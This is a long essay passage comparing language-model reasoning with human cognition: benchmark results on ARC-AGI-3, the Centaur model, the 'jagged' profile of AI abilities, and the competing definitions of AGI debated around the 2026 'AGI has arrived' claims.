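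Language models make some of the same reasoning mistakes as people. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether beliefs interfere with logic. People often accept bad arguments with true conclusions, such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." If the argument is about goats instead of roses, almost everyone sees the mistake. The models showed the same bias. They may have learned it from human writing, so the shared error doesn't prove that they reason by the same mechanism as people.

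Other mistakes reflect the way developers train LLMs. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words, although the cipher works the same way in both cases. A person might also guess from familiar phrases, but someone who knew the method could easily decode an unlikely message letter by letter.

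A much more widely discussed argument about models' errors, made in 2025, has held up poorly. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of discs, accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers supplied the method. Critics replied that the shortest solution doubles in length with each disc and takes 32,767 moves for 15 discs, more than the models had room to write, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Few people could write out 32,767 moves without a mistake either. The study showed that the models of the time were unreliable at long, repetitive procedures, but this doesn't show that they couldn't reason.

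### Centaur and its critics

If models and people make different mistakes, one remedy is to train a model on what people do. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with an LLM from Meta and trained it on the choices of more than 60,000 people. The result was Centaur, the model that Richardson and colleagues consider at most weakly equivalent to human cognition.

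Centaur still predicted people's choices well when the researchers changed the cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option gambling task, or switched to logic problems. The training also made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of human brain scans, though the training data included no scans. These results are more than one would expect from memorised choices alone.

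The critics looked for human limits that a model of the human mind should have but Centaur lacks. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, tested its short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, while Centaur could repeat as many as 256. Its simulated reaction times could be as short as a thousandth of a second, too short for a signal to travel from a person's eye to a finger. Limits on memory and speed shape nearly everything people do, so a model without them must be producing its human-looking choices some other way. This holds even if, as a defender can say, these tests fall outside what Centaur learned.

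In *Not yet AlphaFold for the mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues point out another weakness of Centaur. When it predicts a person's next choice, it is given all the choices that person has made so far, which keeps its predictions close to the person's behaviour. When it has to complete a whole experiment by itself, its behaviour drifts away from people's. A model can predict someone's next choice well by detecting that she tends to repeat herself, without any account of why she does.

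### Games without instructions

Addition, ciphers and psychology experiments appear in LLMs' training data. A better way to compare how LLMs and people learn is to start with something unfamiliar to both.

Chollet had designed his grid puzzles for this purpose, but by 2025 models were solving many of them. In *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argued that this progress was real but limited. They wrote that AI reasoning worked in subjects that the training text covered well, whereas human reasoning was "not similarly bound to knowledge". One model had matched the numbers in a puzzle to the colours they stand for in the benchmark, though the prompt never mentioned colours, so it had evidently been trained on such puzzles.

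The contrast with people is overstated, because people also rely on familiarity. Chase and Simon's chess master lost his advantage in remembering positions when the pieces were placed at random, and most people reason better about subjects they know. But people can learn new games, an ability that Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, tested next.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 handmade, turn-based games on a grid. Nobody tells players what the controls do or what counts as winning, so they have to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels add new rules. The games use no words or cultural knowledge. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions the player takes compared with people.

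At least two people without special training solved each game, which shows that people can solve every game, but not that everyone would find them easy. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark...* (Buntz, 2026) reports that none of the leading models reached 1% at launch, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 0.50%.

Two later models did no better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains why, based on 160 replays. AI coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked their findings.

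The most common problem was identifying an action's effect but not its purpose. One game gives the player a container of paint and a target pattern. By its fourth move Opus had identified that one control turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint. It never connected the two to copy the pattern by turning the container and then dipping it, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Breakout. A slight resemblance was enough for them to waste moves testing rules from the wrong game. People make this mistake too, and a little of it is useful, but a person who thinks a game is Breakout soon drops the idea if there is no ball.

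Winning a level could make matters worse by seeming to confirm a wrong theory. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while acting as if a click teleported its character. It didn't, but the level could be won despite this error. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It scored 2% for the game.

ARC Prize found that the two models failed in different ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory, often the wrong one, and stuck to it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but then moved on to others without acting on it. In a game about mirror images, it noticed the reflection but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5 didn't show its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize had to use a separate mode that asked for more explanation, which makes the comparison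 slightly uneven.

### From near zero to full marks

By November, models were getting almost everything right. The lower scores below come from a standard setup used for every company's model. The higher scores for the last four come from setups that make fuller use of a company's own features for managing memory.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
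| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 5 made the first large gain in performance. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes this gain to the model's logical reasoning and reports that the model completed five games no model had beaten before. The Decoder reports that it also translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which researchers had not seen a model do before.

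A few days later, OpenAI argued that the standard setup understated what its model could do. In that setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and compress long histories. The model then solved all six levels of the paint game, in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such general settings as fair if every customer can use them, but not software made for the benchmark.

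GPT-6 Astra's results in September showed how much memory matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, its best score was 62.7%, at maximum effort. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with effort set to "none".

The setup with preserved reasoning seems the fairer comparison with people, since a human player also remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. But ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard setup as well. The standard setup treats all companies alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. It also leaves visible notes, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that Astra keeps in the other setup, where it did best.

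Astra also learned from less experience than people did. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once the leading models grasped how a game worked, they generally needed no more actions than people. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, because a machine might solve a game only by trying far more things.

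This is a strong result by Chollet's measure, which scores a learner lower the more experience it needs. But the number of actions is only one measure of efficiency. People were paid for their time and for finishing games, so they lost nothing by making a few extra moves, and a quick experiment is often easier than careful thought. Astra could do a great deal of thinking between moves, and the full set of games cost nearly $19,000 to run. Its prior knowledge is also hard to compare with a person's, since it may have practised on many similar games during training.

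In the standard setup, Astra wrote notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the code numbers of coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded the coordinates of each control or which way the player was facing. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one to find a path, one to handle combat, one to predict the guards' patrols and one to check its predictions against what happened.

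Astra forms a theory, tests it and corrects it, as a careful person would. The details are quite different, because Astra writes down coordinates in its own algebraic notation. Hardly anyone plays a puzzle game that way, though a programmer might if the game were hard enough. ARC Prize compared how many actions people and Astra took but didn't examine what people were thinking, so its results can't show how closely Astra's reasoning resembles theirs.

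A much smaller system has since done well with similar methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses with short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. They use an open-source LLM and run on a single graphics card without an internet connection. Nobody trained them on the test games, yet they scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

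ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but not AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had warned at the launch that full marks on these games would not prove AGI. The games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed, reachable goal, which is true of few jobs. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the organisation plans a fourth benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the discovery of hidden rules.

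ARC Prize had announced this position before any model came close, which counts against the charge that it moved the goalposts. It is harder to explain what the games measured if a system can master them all and still be so far from AGI. They probably measured what ARC Prize said they did, the ability to learn the rules of a small unfamiliar world. LLMs can now do this, which was one of the main things people said they couldn't do.

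### The jagged profile

Mitchell's essay describes how AI models can be excellent at one task and surprisingly bad at another that looks much like it. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant remarks like this made models do substantially worse, and some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Mitchell observes that people who have one skill often have similar skills, but that the same isn't true of AI.

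This is compatible with the factor studies, in which models' scores correlate even more strongly than people's, because those correlations compare models with each other rather than with people. Three models might score 90, 93 and 96 on algebra, where people average 50, and 40, 43 and 46 respectively on reading clocks, where people average 90. The models' scores on the two tasks would correlate perfectly, because a model that did better at algebra would do better at reading clocks by the same amount. Each model would still have a jagged profile, far above people at algebra and far below them at reading clocks.

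AI models can score almost the same on the ARC benchmarks' puzzles and very differently on their games. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on the first set of grid puzzles, and they score 81.7% and 83.9%, respectively, on the harder second set. On the games, Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55% and Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44%. Different memory settings might account for part of this gap, but anyone who had seen only the puzzle scores would have expected the two models to be very similar learners.

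The same unevenness appears in AI research. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for eight open-ended research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts, even though choosing good experiments was supposed to require taste that only experience could give.

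Models do much worse at judging proposals for research on AI safety. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which got full marks on ARC-AGI-3, scored below it.

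With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would often score between 45% and 55%, so "below chance" may just mean "no better than guessing". The two tests also differ in that a model running an experiment can use the result to judge its last idea, but a proposal produces no result until somebody carries it out. The only standard for the proposals here was the opinion of experts who don't always agree. The models seem to do best where they can quickly find out whether they are wrong, as in games, programming and computer-checked proofs.

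Mitchell blames the jagged profile on LLMs learning by passively predicting the next word, whereas people explore the world with their bodies, want things and care what happens. The ARC-AGI-3 results, which came three months after her essay, weaken part of this explanation, because Astra explored actively and efficiently without a body. But they don't show that she is wrong about the role of caring, or about the messier situations that most jobs involve.

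Calling AI models "jagged" also treats the human profile of abilities as the standard. A person who can recognise a friend from behind but can't multiply two four-digit numbers in her head would look just as jagged if the standard were a calculator. The practical difficulty is predicting what a model can do. We know the human profile well enough to safely assume that a colleague who can explain a contract clearly can also count its pages, but nobody yet knows which assumptions of this kind are safe with an AI model.

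### Solving and understanding

Models outperform most people by the widest margin in mathematics. Faisal reports that ARC Prize thinks mathematics uses the same abilities as its games, namely finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. It pointed to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and to a proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

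Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that mathematicians really want understanding, and that solving these problems is only a proxy for it.

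The proxy used to be good because a person who solved a famous problem nearly always had to find a new way of looking at it, which others could learn and use elsewhere. If a machine produces a correct proof without giving anyone a new idea, the problem is solved, but mathematicians may know little more than before. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study were in a similar position with AlphaZero's moves, although a written proof at least spells out every step.

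This point is about what people get from a proof and would hold even if the machine understood its own work perfectly, so it differs from Searle's claim that a program understands nothing. But the medallists' distinction also suggests a use for the kind of questioning Turing had in mind. Mathematicians could ask a model which step of its proof matters most, what would go wrong without one of the assumptions, and where else the idea might work. Good answers would be better evidence of understanding than another solved problem.

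## Is general or human-level AI a meaningful target?

The Fields medallists objected that AI companies had made famous problems a target and lost sight of why mathematicians solve them. Other critics make a similar complaint about the industry's biggest target, AGI. How far they are right depends on whether AGI is defined by paid work, the breadth and level of a system's skills, or a profile of human mental abilities, as the leading definitions variously propose.

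### Doing what people are paid to do

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an employment test. He thought a system with true human-level intelligence should be able to do "the tasks for which humans get paid". *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes this test as harder than two other practical tests. In the coffee test, based on a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. In Goertzel's robot college student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and gets a degree.

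OpenAI's charter sets a similar goal: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A clear advantage of definitions like these is that employers already judge whether work is good enough to pay for. But the list of paid tasks changes, partly because of machines. "Computer" was once a job title for a person who did calculations. If machines took over all the work people are now paid for, and people then found new kinds of work, the machines might still fall short on the new list. Freezing the list at some date would solve this, but the charter doesn't give a date.

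Small changes in wording can also change experts' forecasts a lot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey of experts whose median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain unless the experts expected employers to be extraordinarily slow to adopt the machines or understood the two questions differently. The survey predates today's models, so its dates are of little use as forecasts.

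According to *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a more precise test: whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit can be measured, but it has little to do with intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) points out that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent.

### Levels of performance

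In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. They classed systems as narrow or general and graded their performance on five levels:

| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
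| Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including managing its own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for clarification. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo as an example of a "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and notes that the systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reported in spring 2026 that an update of Morris's paper still put them at that level.

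This is a clear improvement on a single line between AGI and everything else. It works less well for models with uneven abilities, because a general system must reach its level on "most" tasks. A model might score at the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten and at the 20th on the other four. It is a Virtuoso if "most" means more than half, but if "most" means eight out of ten, the same model ranks three levels lower, below Competent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scale that grades generality too, with level 4 for success across the majority of human cognitive domains and level 5 for success across all of them. This makes the problem visible, but someone still has to decide how to count domains.

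"Skilled adults" is also a demanding comparison, because it measures translation against the median translator and accounting against the median accountant. No single person matches the median professional in most fields, so no human being would qualify as a Competent AGI. Majumdar complains more generally that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people vary so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools. He calls it a sociological comparison, which is fair, but such comparisons can work well once somebody specifies the people, as when an exam board compares a pupil with others of the same age.

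### Adding up a mind

Hendrycks and colleagues do specify the people. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". They took ten broad abilities from the CHC hierarchy that psychologists use for human test scores, and gave each a weight of 10%. A system with 100% is an AGI. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored as follows:

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
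|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The weights within each component are a little odd. Planning counts for 1% of the total, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Helen Keller, Turing's example of an educated mind, couldn't have scored above 80%, because she could neither see nor hear. One sample mathematics question requires integration by parts, which many graduates have forgotten or never learned. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that full marks represent someone who has mastered every area, and that other weights could be reasonable.

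The total also depends on the choice of average. Adding up the components gives an arithmetic mean. To get a geometric mean, you multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. By that method GPT-5 scores 0%, exactly the same as GPT-4. Here is what would happen if its memory storage improved and nothing else changed:

| Memory storage, out of 10 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Weakest component |
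|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| 10 | 67% | 61% | 30% |

With the arithmetic mean, the first point of memory adds one percentage point to the overall score. With the geometric mean, it adds 49, and the remaining nine points together add only 12 more. The two averages reflect different theories of general intelligence. The arithmetic mean assumes that a strength can make up for a weakness point for point, while the geometric mean assumes that abilities multiply one another, much as the verbal and executive parts of a test item do in process overlap theory. Using the weakest component as the overall score assumes that a mind is only as capable as its weakest ability.

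Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against the arithmetic mean because it lets a system look general while failing completely at something essential. He uses a family of averages that includes all three:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%.

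This avoids picking one theory, but the range from −1 to 1 is also a choice. The result also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. He replaces them with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from collapsing, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0%. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the mean would be 8%, though no conceivable test could distinguish the two levels of memory.

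He also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of Chollet's grid puzzles. The similarity is very weak evidence, since nobody has shown that a score of 50% on those puzzles amounts to half of general intelligence. Small models now score above 80% on them, and hardly anyone would say that these models are 80% of the way to AGI.

The case of Henry Molaison suggests that none of the averages is right. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, yet his IQ stayed above average. A geometric mean would put him at or near zero, which is far too low for a man who could hold a conversation and do crosswords. An arithmetic mean could put him at 90%, though he needed care for the rest of his life. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an imaginary AI with the same profile, warn that their total "could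 be misleading" for this reason, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

### What about newer models?

These scores date from October 2025. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models have no official total. Newer models have clearly improved in general. The best score on Epoch AI's capability scale rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from simple feedback, but GPT-6 Astra has since learned whole games without instructions.

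Memory is harder to score. In one sample question, the system must recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. A model that saves notes and searches them could answer correctly without any change to its network. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness, and they doubt that long texts and searches can replace a memory that keeps learning. They may be right about jobs that last for weeks. But people write grocery lists because their memories are unreliable, and a definition that gives no credit for notes depends partly on how a system remembers as well as whether it does.

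Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, assesses what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They list ten faculties: perception, generation of speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. People and AI systems would do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The human sample would represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. For each faculty, the result would be the percentage of that sample the system outperforms.

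There is no total score, and the comparison group is explicit. Tool use remains a problem, as Burnell and colleagues admit, because a memory test becomes a search test if everyone can look up the answers. They also found few good tests of attention, learning, social cognition or knowledge of one's own thinking, so for now this is a plan for measuring models rather than a report of results.

"Human-level" is a stricter standard than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but this is true only for each faculty separately. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5, close to the usual figure for human tests, about one in eleven would be. Most people are below the median in at least one faculty, and we don't usually conclude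 that they lack general intelligence.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a different problem with borrowing human tests, which is that they rely on the test-taker having the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a candidate can recognise a pedestrian in a chicken costume, because anyone who can see can do that. A machine might pass the test and still hit that pedestrian. This is a reason to add tests of things that people find too easy to mention, though it is harder to know when there are enough of them. The tests in DeepMind's framework are meant to include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

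### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The Next Web (2026) reports that he thought the company had reached AGI but left readers to decide. OpenAI's official account didn't use the term. Three days later, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, and that the stock market didn't react.

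This was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). Fox Business reports that he and Nvidia had previously defined AGI as passing a range of professional exams with top scores. But models had been passing such exams for years, so that definition can't explain why AGI should have arrived in September.

Since neither man named a test for Astra, the AGI Society compared it with tests researchers had proposed, and concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. These are strong results, but they don't show whether Astra outperforms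 people at most paid work, and no computer-based test can show whether it could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

The AGI Society also separates what a company's systems can do from what one of them can do. By OpenAI's account, an unreleased model stronger than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then helped to put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is good evidence about where AI is heading, but it can't show that Astra is an AGI. (A person doesn't get credit for a colleague's discovery either, even if she typed it up.)

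Aguilera Briones had already used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a claim of this kind against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It met only the definitions based on performance. It failed those based on human ability profiles and on efficient learning, and it could not be judged on the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and Astra's efficient learning might change at least one of the results. Even so, people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

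Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but he answered Huang with ten harder tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success on eight of the ten would count as strong evidence of generality.

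The charge is only half fair. Marcus made the bet at the end of 2024, before the definition and well before Astra, so he didn't invent harder tests to exclude Astra. But he did have two different standards at the same time. The tasks in the bet include making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, which nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail to do. He was entitled to bet on that, but it is a poor test of whether a machine has reached the human level.

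### Would "superhuman adaptable intelligence" be better?

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). They say that a useful definition must set a feasible goal, be consistent (it can't claim generality without being general), and let people assess progress. They reject most well-known definitions of AGI on these grounds. They consider Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because human abilities aren't truly general, and Morris's infeasible because it requires high performance on a wide range of tasks with finite resources. They say progress toward OpenAI's can't be assessed because the list of tasks to test would never stop growing.

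The verdicts are not very careful. OpenAI's sentence about economically valuable work appears twice in their table. They attribute it to Morris in one row and call it inconsistent, then attribute it to OpenAI in the other and call it impossible to assess. As they note, a definition can fail in two ways, but a reader would not guess from the table that the two rows give the same definition.

SAI is a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. It is measured by how fast it learns new skills. How well does this definition meet the three criteria?

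Taken literally, it isn't feasible, because plenty of people play noughts and crosses perfectly and no machine can exceed perfect play. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would easily fix this. Goldfeder and colleagues think SAI avoids the bigger problem of finite resources, because the system only has to be able to learn each task, not do all of them at once. That is an advantage over a system that must have every skill from the start. But Morris also counts learning new skills as part of generality, so the two goals are closer than they appear in Goldfeder and colleagues' table.

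SAI does well on consistency mainly because its name leaves out the word "general". A system that can learn anything people can do, and more, has general intelligence in the sense of learning ability. Goldfeder and colleagues also insist that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, but a system that met their definition would have to be able to learn both. The two ideas are compatible if a single learner produces separate specialists, which is a sensible design. The learner would still be general, even if each specialist were as narrow as AlphaFold, the program they use as their model of success.

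Assessment is the weakest part of Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in one hour and protein folding in ten, and another system's times are reversed. Which adapts faster depends on how the tasks are weighted, which they don't specify. They restrict the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but say they haven't defined utility and that the choice of definition doesn't affect their argument. It does, because nobody can tell which tasks to test without a definition. They also dismiss OpenAI's definition because it needs an endless list of tasks, but "any task humans can do" needs one too.

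Speed alone is also a bad measure, since a program with a built-in chess strategy needs no time to learn chess. Chollet's formula deals with this by penalizing the learner for prior knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to his, but their measure leaves out this penalty, which his needs to work.

Adaptability is still a reasonable goal, and arguably a better one than a fixed list of skills, because the list will be out of date before anyone finishes it. But SAI is one kind of AGI under a new name, and it has the same problem of how to choose tasks.

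### Should researchers give up on a single goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would object to SAI too, because they don't think the field should have one overriding goal. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. People who use the same word may wrongly believe that they agree. Money, luck or a benchmark's popularity may decide what researchers work on. Developers who promise that a system will be general can put off saying what it is for, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "generality debt". Engineers also struggle to test a product properly if nobody will specify the conditions in which it is supposed to work.

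They propose pursuing many specific goals and letting more disciplines and communities help choose them. They concede that better definitions might be enough, but they think AGI has acquired so much cultural meaning that careful definitions won't stop people from projecting hopes and fears onto it. What happened in September 2026 supports their view, since Huang used none of the careful definitions that had been available for years.

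They are less convincing about what to do instead. If the field must have an overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is admirable but at least as vague as AGI, and people have disagreed about it for much longer. It is also unclear how much harm the term "AGI" does. Researchers chased benchmark scores before AGI was fashionable, and would probably continue if everyone stopped using the term.

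Hanna and Bender argue that the vagueness of "AGI" helps people who want money and freedom from regulation, because a technology that will supposedly solve everything makes present problems look minor. They cite a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States and a former Google chief executive's view that AGI will solve climate change. Such motives are a good reason to check who is offering a definition, especially when a contract or share price depends on it. The Next Web notes, for example, that Huang, who sells the chips, was replying to the man whose company built OpenAI's campus.

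But a concept can be meaningful even if people exploit it. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words, which leaves out how many different tasks people can now give them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", raise the more practical objection that AGI isn't a milestone, because nothing in particular has to happen when a system reaches it. In their view, its effects depend on how quickly businesses, schools and governments find ways of using it, which usually takes decades. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* similarly notes that to transform a society, a general technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to other inventions.

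The stock market's lack of reaction to Huang's announcement fits this view fairly well. The view is weaker for systems that their makers can use themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues define "recursive AI" as AI that can do all AI research and development without people. A company with such a system could feel its effects before hospitals and tax offices changed how they work.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature, whatever the definition, because the abilities it would depend on aren't ready. It doesn't reject the goal, but proposes adaptive intelligence as an intermediate stage. This is reasonable advice about the order of work, though it assumes that AGI is a definite enough goal to have stages leading to it.

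### A direction and a finishing line

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to driving to the Bay Area. Someone who sets out from New York can drive west for days before she needs to know exactly where the Bay Area begins, or whether she will end up in San Francisco or San Jose. A vague goal can give a clear direction as long as the possible destinations are close together compared with the distance left to travel.

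This describes the early history of AGI quite well. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". AI programs were so narrow then that every definition of AGI called for machines that could do more kinds of thing. The term helped a small group of researchers find one another and work on a problem that most of the field had set aside. They did not yet need to know whether the final test would be doing a job, earning a degree or making a cup of coffee.

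The comparison also explains why the arguments have become worse, since a driver near the end of a journey needs an address. A model that learns unfamiliar games faster than people do, but has no body and doesn't permanently learn from its work, is already AGI by some definitions and far from it by others. More progress in mathematics would not bring it closer to making coffee. At this stage, engineers can no longer decide what to work on just by aiming for AGI.

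Goertzel also called the human level "an arbitrary point", and on a scale of intelligence it probably is. But it matters in practice because people have designed offices, laws and tools around human abilities, and job descriptions leave out most of what a job requires because any adult can do it. A machine that lacked no important human ability could take over such a job without anyone redesigning it, but if it lacked even one, it may need a person beside it, even if it excels at everything else.

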